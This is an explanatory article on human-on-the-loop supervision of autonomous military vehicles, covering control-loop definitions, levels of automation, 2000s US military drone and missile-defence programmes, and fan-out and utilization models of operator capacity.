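# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous military systems

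## What it means for an operator to be on the loop

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches it and can redirect or stop it. The phrase is common in military robotics, where it describes the people who oversee uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. An operator is "in the loop" when the machine waits for that person's decision before it takes a given action, and "out of the loop" when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. All three phrases come from the engineering idea of a control loop, though people now use that idea much more loosely.

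### Four vehicles and a planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a workstation from which one person directs four simulated vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and a drone that carries missiles. The vehicles search an area for an unknown number of moving targets, track the ones they find, and attack the hostile ones.

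Each of these vehicles carries a computer running an automated planner, software that assigns tasks to vehicles and works out their routes and schedules. Nobody flies the vehicles by hand. The onboard planners divide the work by auction. Each planner bids on a task according to how much the task would raise the score of its own vehicle's plan, and the highest bidder gets the task. The score comes from the objective function, a formula that expresses the mission's aims as a number so that software can rank plans. Planning for four vehicles and ten tasks takes less than a second.

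Plans go out of date quickly as new targets appear and old ones are lost, so the software computes new plans during the mission, which is called replanning. When it finds a schedule that it predicts will score 10% better than the current one, a button on the operator's screen turns green and flashes. Pressing the button shows three schedules side by side: the current one, the proposed one, and an editable working copy. If the software has left out a task the operator cares about, the operator can drag it into the working copy, and the software recomputes the schedule. The software removes the task again if the vehicles lack the time or fuel for it or if more important tasks take precedence. The operator then accepts the proposal, accepts the edited version, or cancels and keeps the current schedule.

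Cummings and colleagues call this a human-on-the-loop system. But the new schedule takes effect only after the operator approves it, so by the definitions above the operator is in the loop. Both descriptions have some merit because of how the control loop works.

### The control loop and supervisory control

A control loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In an aircraft that holds its altitude automatically, the altimeter is the sensor. The autopilot is the controller, which compares the measured altitude with the one the pilot has set and computes a correction. The actuator moves a control surface on the tail, the aircraft climbs or sinks a little, and the cycle repeats with a new measurement. A pilot who flies by hand takes the controller's place in the loop and has to keep making corrections.

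In supervisory control, a concept developed by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, a computer runs the fast control loop and a person acts through a second, slower one. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as people setting a computer's starting conditions, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its sensors and actuators. The computer needs only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor to respond to new information. They also allow a looser sense, in which the computer processes data for display, or expands a short command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The supervisor may not be able to tell which is happening, because everything they see and do passes through the computer.

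The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, who receive general directives, fill in the details and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who notices a passenger coming and pushes the button to reopen the doors.

Their scheme has two levels of computer. The upper level deals with the person and the lower level with the tasks. One upper computer can serve many lower ones, which makes it conceivable for one person to run several vehicles. In the four-vehicle case, the ground station is the upper level and the onboard planners are the lower. The onboard planners cycle once a second, while the experimenters prompted the operator to consider a new schedule every 30 seconds to two minutes.

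The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Small adjustments go back and forth almost immediately during monitoring. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and the supervisor uses what they have learned to change the planning later still.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most current talk of humans in loops no longer reflects this engineering. They point out that in Sheridan's diagrams, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators, so the path returns to where it began. In a system that makes decisions about people, such as one that sorts hospital patients, information comes from many sources and the outcome does not routinely return to them. The objection is weaker for uncrewed vehicles,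 because a drone's observations change the plan, the plan moves the drone, and the drone then observes something else.

Their second distinction, between an information loop and a control loop, matters more here. A person can be in an information loop, as when a colleague keeps them informed by e-mail, without having any part in the control loop. An on-the-loop operator needs a connection to both, to be able to see when something is going wrong and send a command, such as an abort, that reaches the vehicle in time.

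### What happens if the operator does nothing

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop machines differ in what they do when the operator gives no command. *Trusted Autonomy* defines a human-in-the-loop machine as one that works for a period, then stops and waits for a command before it continues. A human-on-the-loop machine can carry out the whole task independently while a person monitors or supervises it.

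Aviation researchers use a parallel pair of terms. Under management by consent, the system acts only if the operator approves its proposal. Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. Wilson and colleagues find the first term in Charles Billings's 1991 work on aircraft automation, and note that consent requires the pilot to be involved and so to have some awareness of what is going on. Management by exception doesn't require this involvement, so the lack of a veto doesn't show whether the operator has studied the plan and agrees with it or is busy with something else.

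Under these definitions, an operator is on the loop only if they can intervene "in time". If the veto window closes before a person could understand what the machine is about to do, the operator is out of the loop for that action, whatever the arrangement is called. A radio failure can have the same effect. Cummings and colleagues consider it an advantage of their onboard planners that the vehicles can carry out their plans when the link to the ground station is poor or lost. While the link is down, the operator can neither see nor stop them.

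Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost track of what the automation is doing. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, also class supervisory control and monitoring themselves as forms of out-of-the-loop performance, even when the operator accepts or rejects a computer's actions. In their usage, the operator whom a military engineer calls "on the loop" is already out of it, and so are many whom the engineer calls "in the loop". The engineer's terms describe the operator's authority over an action, while Kaber and Endsley's describe what the operator knows and can still do. An operator can have full authority to stop a vehicle but only a hazy idea of what it is doing.

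### Levels of automation, function by function

There are more than three positions between manual control and full autonomy. Researchers usually trace the standard scale of automation to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. The version below paraphrases the one in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory.

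| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
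| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Makes every decision, acts, and ignores the person |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception, so the line between in the loop and on the loop falls between them. Level 10 is out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because much depends on whether the operator can still reverse the action. An operator who is told that a drone has turned north can turn it back, but a report that it has fired a missile comes too late to protect the target.

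A single number for a system's level of automation doesn't show how automation varies across its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to the operator.

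The four-vehicle system shows how uneven the result can be. The operator has on-the-loop control of routes. When gathering information, a vehicle with time to spare follows the path that its software rates most likely to reveal new targets, without anyone's approval. An operator who dislikes the pattern can mark a different area on the map, and the planners then reassign vehicles to search it.

The analysis is partly automatic. The software divides the map into cells and gives each one a probability of containing an undiscovered target. After a vehicle has observed a fraction *f* of a cell, the software multiplies the cell's probability by 1 − *f*. For example, a cell at 40% drops to 10% after a vehicle has observed three quarters of it. But when a vehicle finds a target, the operator has to label it hostile, friendly or unknown.

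At the decision stage, the software proposes a schedule and the operator approves it, which is level 5. However, the onboard planners may swap tasks between vehicles without the operator's approval if this doesn't make the overall plan worse. The level of automation also varies at the action stage. The vehicles fly their routes unprompted and return to base for fuel without any operator involvement, but the armed drone shadows a hostile target and fires only after the operator has confirmed the classification and approved the launch.

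So the same person, in the same ten minutes, is on the loop for routes, in the loop for new schedules and weapon release, and not involved in refuelling. Cummings and colleagues call the operator "on the loop" in reference to the vehicles' moment-to-moment behaviour, and the label is fair for that. It fits individual functions better than whole systems. The U.S. Air Force similarly expects different functions to sit at different levels of autonomy, including human-on-the-loop supervisory control, and expects control to pass back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances change. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI and ethics, adds that many people who use the phrase "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean, which could be a commander's strategic decision or a split-second operational task.

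Other writers use the three labels for stages in a whole system's life. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* calls for a human in the loop during testing, training and early fielding, and treats on-the-loop operation as a precautionary phase before systems run without a person. That may be a sensible order for extending trust to a machine, but it doesn't help describe a system whose routes and weapons are under different levels of human control at the same time.

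The scale was partly meant to predict how operators would perform, but it has limits. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for instance, compared various levels in a dynamic control task, in light of claims that intermediate levels keep operators involved and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber's later criticism that such models may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that their predictions can fail to match observations of real operations. The levels are useful for stating who may do what, but not for establishing how well an operator will do it.

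### Monitoring a mission and steering a planner

In American military robotics of the 2000s, the on-the-loop role covered two jobs that are easily confused. One was to monitor a mission. The vehicles flew a preset programme, and the operator watched for a failed engine, a wrong turn or a target the sensors had misread, and stepped in if needed. The other was to steer the planner by adding search areas, changing priorities and editing the schedule, often when nothing had gone wrong.

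In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle, the first job is mostly monitoring and intervening, and the second is mostly planning and instructing. Chen and colleagues note that the two are connected, since how much monitoring and intervention a task needs depends on the quality of the earlier planning and instruction. The two jobs still place different demands on the operator. Monitoring takes steady attention and a sense of what normal operation looks like. Chen and colleagues warn that at the top of the automation scale, monitoring becomes a vigilance task, and operators grow complacent and make mistakes.

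A person who steers a planner has to know what the objective function leaves out. Cummings and colleagues describe planning algorithms as brittle because they account only for quantities that the designers thought important in advance. Sheridan and Hennessy made a similar point in 1984, when they wrote that people seemed better than computers at handling unusual situations partly because engineers could not write down the criteria for success. An operator who suspects that targets are hiding in a far corner of the map can supply that judgment, which the objective function lacks. The operator can also be wrong and replace a good plan with a worse one.

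Operators who fail at monitoring usually do so by missing something, so a test of monitoring has to include something for them to catch. A test of steering needs to compare the mission with and without the operator's changes. Good results on one test are weak evidence of how an operator will do on the other, even when one person does both jobs at a single screen.

### The kinds of evidence

The workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's report spent much of its time on how to study such operators. Researchers could observe real systems at work, but would have no experimental control. They could build large simulations, but these are expensive and need trained participants. Or they could simplify the task for the laboratory and risk leaving out the condition that matters.

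Evidence on military operators comes from several kinds of sources, including programme documents, capacity models and simulator experiments. Programme documents record what an agency meant to buy and what job it intended for the operator, sometimes well before anyone did that job. Capacity models estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, and these estimates are only as good as their assumptions about how long a vehicle can go without attention. Simulator experiments are the best way to find out whether the operator made a difference, because the experimenter can run a mission with and without the operator's help. However, the simulated conditions are forgiving. In Cummings and colleagues' simulation, for example, no vehicle could be destroyed.

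Flight trials use real aircraft, weather and radio links, but usually for a small number of rehearsed runs. The only evidence of what operators do when lives are at stake comes from accident and combat records, which have no comparison group and often have large gaps. Legal and technical definitions can establish what a commander or manufacturer has to provide for, but only trials, experiments and records can show whether a person could stop the machine in the seconds available.

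## How military documents of the 2000s described the operator's role

Military planners had given operators the job of supervising autonomous vehicles by the early 2000s, but the documents found here don't show that the job was called "on the loop" that early. Plans for uncrewed combat aircraft described the job in some detail by 2002, and a US Army study had described a version of it for missile crews by 1994. The earliest dated use of the phrase found here is from May 2009, in the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which sets out the service's hopes for its drones. Earlier uses may well exist, especially since the Air Force drew on older Pentagon and service papers when it wrote the plan.

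### Missile crews as supervisors

Air defence crews became supervisors before drone crews did. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a paper for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the change through several generations of equipment. Gun crews found aircraft by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. Later, a command system called Missile Minder recommended which missile units should engage which targets, and operators could let it issue the commands for an entire air battle. In the early 1980s the Army fielded the Patriot missile system, which moved some of this decision-making into the weapon so that a crew could handle more threats at once.

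A Patriot operator can switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode when a ballistic missile approaches. Hawley and colleagues call this "trading" control to the computer. In automatic mode the crew only monitors the engagement, so the switch puts the operator on the loop.

*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), written for the Army Research Institute, had already described this change of role. Hawley wrote that the operator's job was increasingly "monitoring a computer controller and intervening in the case of abnormal situations", and he called the operator a supervisory controller or system manager. This role is very close to what "on the loop" came to mean. His examples included the Patriot, which was already in service, so his description is better evidence of practice than a forecast would be.

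Hawley also warned that operators who interact less with a system can lose track of what is happening, and that their skills fade when they seldom use them. As one remedy, he considered flexible automation, which lets operators hand tasks to the computer when they are busy and take them back later. However, operators then have the extra work of programming the automation and switching it on and off. Eleven years later, Hawley and colleagues wrote that the supervisor's role in air defence, and the support and training it required, were still poorly understood.

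### The Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle

*Heavyweight Contender* (Tirpak, 2002), an *Air Force Magazine* article about the Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV), gives the fullest early description of the drone operator's role. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted a stealthy drone that could attack heavily defended targets, and Boeing was building the prototype, the X-45A. The operator would sit at a remote workstation with no joystick and probably wouldn't be a pilot. He or she would start missions, monitor the condition of "probably three to five vehicles at once" on their way to the target, and consent to the release of weapons. The aircraft would do everything else, including taking off, identifying the target, attacking it and landing.

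By the definitions used so far, this operator is on the loop for the flight and in the loop for weapon release. But the operator approves or rejects a target that the aircraft has already identified. How well the operator can check that identification depends on what the screen shows and how much time there is to study it, and Tirpak gives no details of either.

A later version, Block 20, was supposed to detect new air-defence threats while it circled the battlefield and attack them autonomously. George Muellner, the head of Boeing's advanced development unit, described how several UCAVs would locate an enemy radar together, decide among themselves which was best placed to attack, and strike it. Tirpak applies the requirement for consent to every version of the aircraft, so "autonomously" probably refers to finding the target and dividing up the work, though the word could also be read to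 include the decision to fire.

*Combat-Survivable Unmanned Aircraft Take Flight* (Lawlor, 2003), an article published by the military communications association AFCEA, describes a similar plan. Colonel Earl Wyatt, who managed the UCAV programme at DARPA, wanted one operator to control several aircraft as a "battle manager", using information the aircraft sent back about their condition, targets and progress along the route. Lawlor cautions that people who work on drones can use "autonomous" to mean preprogrammed, so Wyatt's "battle manager" might only have to monitor fixed routes, or might also have to judge new plans.

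These were plans, and they changed quickly. In autumn 2001, the Air Force intended to store short-range UCAVs in containers and ship them to a war zone when needed. By July 2002, Tirpak reports, it wanted an aircraft a third larger that could refuel in the air and fly to its targets from the United States. It hoped to field the first 14 in 2008. The figure of three to five aircraft per operator was also a hope, and Tirpak gives no test results to support it. In 2004, a programme press release, *X-45A Demonstrates First Multi-Vehicle Operations*, announced the first flight of two X-45As under one operator's supervision.

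### Ground robots and supervisory control

The Army expected less of robots on the ground. The Army Science Board, an independent group that advises the Secretary of the Army, published *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues* (Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues, 2002). The Army official who commissioned the study thought completely autonomous robots were unlikely before about 2020. Until then, soldiers would have to drive robots by remote control or use supervisory control, which he described as letting the robot handle the routine parts of a mission and taking over by remote control in the critical parts.

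The soldier supervising the robot has more to do by hand than the UCAV operator, who would have no joystick for taking over. Both leave routine movement to the machine, but in a crisis the soldier needs the skill to drive the robot, while the UCAV operator needs to know which commands will change what the aircraft does.

Mulgaonkar and colleagues expected people to control most military robots closely in the near and medium term. They considered autonomy harder on the ground than in the air because terrain varies so much and robots must work near people. They rated the autonomy of existing machines on a scale from 0 to 10. The Panther, a vehicle the Army had used to check for mines in Bosnia, scored 0, like a remote-controlled toy. The Predator drone scored 3 because it followed a scripted mission. An experimental Army vehicle from the Demo III programme scored 3 or 4. No machine reached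 9 or 10.

An Army technology plan included in the study gives the Demo III vehicle's baseline as six operator interventions per kilometre. It sets goals of one intervention per kilometre and a cross-country speed of 40 kilometres an hour. A robot that met both goals would still need an operator's help every 90 seconds, which is frequent for someone who is meant to supervise several robots or do another job.

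Mulgaonkar and colleagues, who advised the Army, found that no existing programme took a systematic approach to how people and complex robots should interact. They warned that similarly careless design had led to catastrophes elsewhere, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS *Vincennes*. They argued that designers should first define what the soldier and robot need to do together, and only then build the screens and controls.

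### Limits on the number of vehicles per operator

In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003), the U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board concluded that automatic flight control was well developed but that "mission management" was the weak point. This included automation, the operator's interface and algorithms for replanning during a mission. These technologies limited both how well drones performed and how many one operator could handle. The board had recommended work on them in 1996 but found that little had followed.

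This finding helps explain why the operator's role grew from monitoring a mission to also directing planning software. An autopilot can keep five aircraft on course, but it can't decide which of them should go after a new target. If the operator has to work that out for each aircraft, five may be too many. Replanning software can take over some of this work, but someone then has to set its priorities and check its results.

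The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board listed "operator situation awareness" among the technologies that still needed work for the Predator, the Global Hawk and the UCAV. Mica Endsley, who classes supervisors as "out of the loop" in her research with Kaber, sat on the board's mission management panel. The Air Force therefore had expert advice about this problem while the UCAV was still a prototype.

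The X-45 then became part of the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, or J-UCAS. *Shepherding J-UCAS*, an interview in Military & Aerospace Electronics, includes a question about remote control. The answer was that the aircraft would be highly autonomous but would allow "flexible human intervention". This could mean that the operator approves each important action, or that the aircraft carries on unless the operator objects.

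The planned procedure for landing on an aircraft carrier was more specific. SpaceDaily reported that a J-UCAS aircraft would take instructions directly from the carrier's air traffic controllers, while its operator would normally monitor the exchange without taking part. This amounts to on-the-loop supervision. The demonstration that SpaceDaily covered was meant to check the data link, so the pilots of a stand-in aircraft carried out the instructions by hand. It therefore provides no evidence about how well an operator could supervise an automatic landing.

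### When "on the loop" appeared

The sources describe similar jobs under several names, as the table below shows.

| Date | Source | The operator's job | Name for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Hawley | Monitors a computer controller and intervenes when something abnormal happens | Supervisory controller, system manager |
| July 2002 | Tirpak | Starts missions, monitors several aircraft and consents to weapon release | Supervising operator |
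| September 2002 | Mulgaonkar and colleagues | Leaves routine phases to the robot and takes remote control in critical ones | Supervisory control |
| March 2003 | Lawlor | Manages several aircraft using the information they send back | Battle manager |
| 2004 | Boeing | Supervises the aircraft and can overrule any of its actions | "In the loop" |
| May 2009 | U.S. Air Force | Monitors the execution of certain decisions and can override the system | "Man on the loop", "on the loop" |

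The U.S. Air Force used the newer phrase, "on the loop," in two passages of the Flight Plan, with different meanings. In a list of ten assumptions, it wrote that robust command and control "creates the capability of supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of drones. Here the phrase means what Sheridan called supervisory control.

The second passage, from a section on the path to autonomy, predicts that people will more and more often be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", watching as the machine carries out some of the decisions. The loop is the OODA loop, a military model in which a combatant observes a situation, orients themselves, decides what to do and acts. The Air Force expected that by 2047 technology would be able to complete this cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds.

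These two loops involve very different amounts of delegation. An autopilot closing a control loop might correct a small error in altitude, while a machine that goes through the OODA loop by itself decides what to do in combat, which could include whom to attack. The plan's single phrase therefore covers both supervising how a drone flies and watching it make tactical decisions.

The second use also raises a timing problem. The U.S. Air Force wanted people to remain able to override the system or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously" during a mission. However, when a machine makes a decision in a microsecond, nobody can review it before the machine acts. A supervisor might stop the next action or set limits in advance, but would be out of the loop for the decision just made.

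Both passages put the phrase in quotation marks, perhaps because people already used it in conversation or because it seemed new enough to need marking off. The phrase could be older than the May 2009 written use. By 2012 Cummings and colleagues were using "human-on-the-loop" for their four-vehicle workstation.

The Flight Plan mostly describes a future role. Its near-term step was multi-aircraft control, in which one crew handles several drones and software flies the basic parts of the mission "with man in the loop". The Air Force wanted to improve this for the Predator and Reaper, which it already flew, by late in the 2010 budget year. Full autonomy came in the plan's last phase, from 2025 to 2047. Even the first steps depended on funding. In 2009, a year after the date once set for fielding the UCAV, the Air Force was still planning to demonstrate better ways for one crew to control several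 drones. These plans do not show how many aircraft operators actually supervised.

### Why the services wanted the role

One attraction was that fewer people could run more vehicles. The U.S. Air Force expected multi-aircraft control and the related changes in training and organisation to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. Transit is the easiest part of a mission to automate, because the aircraft is only travelling to or from its area of operations. The Air Force also imagined one pilot eventually directing a swarm of aircraft. The Army wanted to divide the functions of a heavy armoured vehicle among several lighter ones, most of them uncrewed. According to Mulgaonkar and colleagues, the small crew controlling such a group would need most of its vehicles to be essentially autonomous.

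These savings were forecasts. In 2003, the U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board noted that drones were adding to the existing force, which left a staffing problem to resolve. The Air Force also expected personnel costs to shift from operations, maintenance and training to design and development. A service could therefore halve the number of operators per aircraft and still reduce its total paid staff by less than half.

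Speed was another reason for automation. Hawley argued in 1994 that ballistic missiles approach so quickly that air defence crews need computers to help them decide when to engage. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force extended this argument to air combat more generally. It wrote that drones able to act with little human input would greatly shorten decision times, and that it would need this ability to counter enemy drones as those became more automated.

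The case for letting a machine act without waiting for human approval is strongest in missile defence, where the missile's flight time limits the time available for a decision. It is weaker for a drone circling over a fixed target, since a commander can usually wait for a person to check. A machine that decides faster also leaves its supervisor less time to notice a mistake.

The services also worried about their data links. According to the J-UCAS interview in Military & Aerospace Electronics, the aircraft was to be autonomous because it would operate at long distances and because combat can degrade communications. The U.S. Air Force accepted in 2009 that no network can guarantee that a message will arrive, and noted that an enemy can jam the weak GPS signals that drones rely on.

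Satellite links were also expensive. Commercial capacity cost about $40,000 per megahertz per year, and the U.S. Air Force estimated that 50 Predator and Reaper patrols would need about $25 million of it a year. If drones flew in formation, perhaps only one would need the link during some phases of flight.

Unreliable communication links are an awkward argument for on-the-loop supervision because the supervisor also depends on them. The Flight Plan made supervisory control conditional on robust command and control. The U.S. Air Force wanted to keep crewed aircraft that could threaten strategic targets in case the links failed or political leaders were unwilling to use autonomous strikes.

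### Keeping the operator in the loop

Many people who promoted these systems also insisted that the operator would stay in the loop. Before the X-45A first flew, Colonel Mike Leahy of the UCAV programme said in *Experts*, an article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, that "unmanned" did not mean "autonomous", and that a human battle manager would always be in the loop to select and attack targets. In a 2004 J-UCAS briefing, Boeing promised an "operator always in the loop with the ability to trump any system actions". Reising and Taylor, introducing the work of a NATO task group, wrote that no system is truly uninhabited because operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion".

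These three statements describe different amounts of control, though they sound alike. Leahy's battle manager chooses the targets and so is in the loop for attacks. An operator who can only "trump" an action may be watching a machine that acts without prior approval, which most people would now call "on the loop". Reising and Taylor's wording is broad enough to cover both. Boeing's briefing describes the role without using the words "on the loop", so a search for them would miss it. This is one reason the phrase is a poor guide to how old the role is.

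Some arguments for keeping a person involved were about ability. The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board judged that every mission includes some tasks that machines do better and some that people do better. Machines can stay on watch for a long time and process large amounts of data, while people are better at interpreting images in context and making sound decisions quickly. The board concluded that the two would get the best results by working together, although this doesn't settle who should have the final say over a given action.

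Other arguments were legal and ethical. The U.S. Air Force's Flight Plan would allow machines to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had settled whether machines should have this power at all, in what circumstances, and who would be responsible for their mistakes. The Air Force wanted these questions answered soon so that policy would guide the technology rather than be guided by it. The Pentagon addressed some of them in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

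If leaders allowed some autonomy, the U.S. Air Force wanted commanders to set the level by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they already set rules of engagement for their personnel. An operator could then shift between being in the loop and on the loop during a flight. The operator might have to approve every action in one phase and only monitor in the next, and would need to know at each moment whether the aircraft would wait for approval.

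## Models of how many vehicles one operator can supervise

Whether one operator can supervise three to five aircraft, as the UCAV's planners hoped, depends on how long each aircraft can operate alone and how long the operator needs to help one that needs it. In the early 2000s, researchers turned this idea into a formula that is easy to use but tends to overestimate how many vehicles one operator can supervise.

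### Fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. Someone must set the acceptable level, which for a search robot might be a minimum speed towards its goal.

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combined the two quantities. One robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT / (IT + NT). Fan-out, their estimate of how many robots a person can operate at once, is the inverse of that share:

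fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

They used the term "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" (IT) because most of the operator's work is mental and hard to time. Later authors generally use IT.

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. It takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time, so the fan-out, the maximum number of drones one operator can supervise, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The operator can supervise five only in a perfect rotation, spending 15 seconds on each and returning to the first just as it needs help again. This leaves no spare time, so if one drone takes 25 seconds instead of 15, each of the other four waits 10 seconds for its turn.

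Even in the perfect rotation, the five drones may not all be doing useful work. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), point out that a car keeps moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up. If the drones are like the factory robot, only four of the five perform acceptably at any moment, because the operator is always attending to the fifth.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down, which is no use if the aim is to reach a target quickly. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might run alone for longer, but writing those orders could take more time than it saves.

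### Simulator tests of the formula

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out by having groups of eight people race for cash prizes to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots. The tests used three types of robot, all with the same controls. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second could bounce its way around small ones, and the third planned a route through the parts of the maze its sensors could detect. On average, players kept 1.5 of the simple robots, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones active at once.

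Better autonomy clearly let people run more robots. The formula itself was harder to test because the experimenters couldn't measure interaction time directly. Instead, they estimated it by dividing each robot type's average active time by the measured fan-out. They reasoned that the result should be the same for all three types, since the controls were the same. The first two tests showed no significant difference. In a third test, which used a smaller display that forced players to scroll, the result for the simple robots differed from the others. Players could barely keep one simple robot moving, and spent their time entering commands with very little planning.

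The researchers had first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The figures were consistently too high, because real users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it a closer goal when they didn't trust it with a distant one. A manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can fly unattended would be too high for the same reason.

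In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that older models made overoptimistic predictions because neglect time mixes robot ability with human behaviour. Perkins splits it into what the robot can do and how the person chooses to distribute attention, and reports that the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better in three experiments.

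### The 70% ceiling

Operators cannot stay fully busy for long, so researchers also limit utilization, the share of mission time an operator spends on tasks, usually to 70%. In the example, the operator is busy 60% of the time with three drones and 80% with four, so the 70% limit allows three drones, while fan-out allows five.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) states the limit on utilization as 0.7 of operating time and attributes it to people's cognitive and physical limitations. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) states that performance gets significantly worse above 70%. It cites a 2007 study of operator capacity by Cummings and Guerlain, a 1983 book by William Rouse on models of human-machine interaction, and a 1978 analysis of air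 traffic controllers' workload by D. K. Schmidt. The 2008 paper's own experiment didn't test the limit, because it kept the number of aircraft at four and never raised utilization step by step to find where performance dropped.

A ceiling on operator utilization below 100% makes sense because jobs arrive unevenly. Mitchell and colleagues treat the operator as a queue with a single server. In the simplest textbook queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is 1.5 times the average job length at 60% utilization, 2.3 times at 70% and four times at 80%. The wait rises more steeply as utilization increases, but there is no sudden jump at 70%. Waits are shorter when there are only a few vehicles, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't make new requests.

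The right ceiling on operator utilization probably varies with the job, so I would treat 70% as a rule of thumb. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a system that gives the operator rest time to keep utilization between the level at which people respond fastest and a threshold the designer chooses.

Averages can also make a workload look safer than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of one robot at a time, that ten robots learning physical tasks would keep a shared operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. Under the 70% ceiling, one person could supervise 82 robots on the least demanding task. *Reverse to Advance* warns that these averages don't give the maximum number of robots that could need help at once or the longest they could wait.

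### Waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell corrected fan-out by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one (WTQ), or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help (WTSA). It also waits while the operator works out what to do and issues the command (WTI), but interaction time already includes this. Their formula is:

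FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1, where WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

IT(WTI) is the interaction time including that last wait, not a product of IT and WTI. Each Σ is the sum of the individual waits of one kind.

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 5 to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. The 70% ceiling also allowed three drones, but for a different reason, and recalculating utilization shows that the two limits can differ. Each drone's cycle is now 90 seconds, made up of 60 seconds of acceptable flight, 15 of waiting and 15 of attention.

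| Drones | Operator busy, no waiting | Operator busy, 15 seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 83% |

When drones have to wait for attention, supervising four keeps the operator's utilization under the ceiling, even though the drones get worse service. A drone that waits unnoticed adds no work for the operator, so low utilization can mean that the operator is missing drones that need attention.

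The effect of a wait depends on the mission. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a drone with spare time in its schedule can wait with little effect until that time runs out, after which it misses its target.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The participants monitored the drones and rerouted them when threats or targets changed. Each participant used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

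The paper describes operators of this last version as "on-the-loop". It appeared in March 2008, so the phrase was in print fourteen months before the Air Force's May 2009 Flight Plan, mentioned above.

Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits caused by queues. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the measured waits lowered predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with management by exception, but even then operators sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

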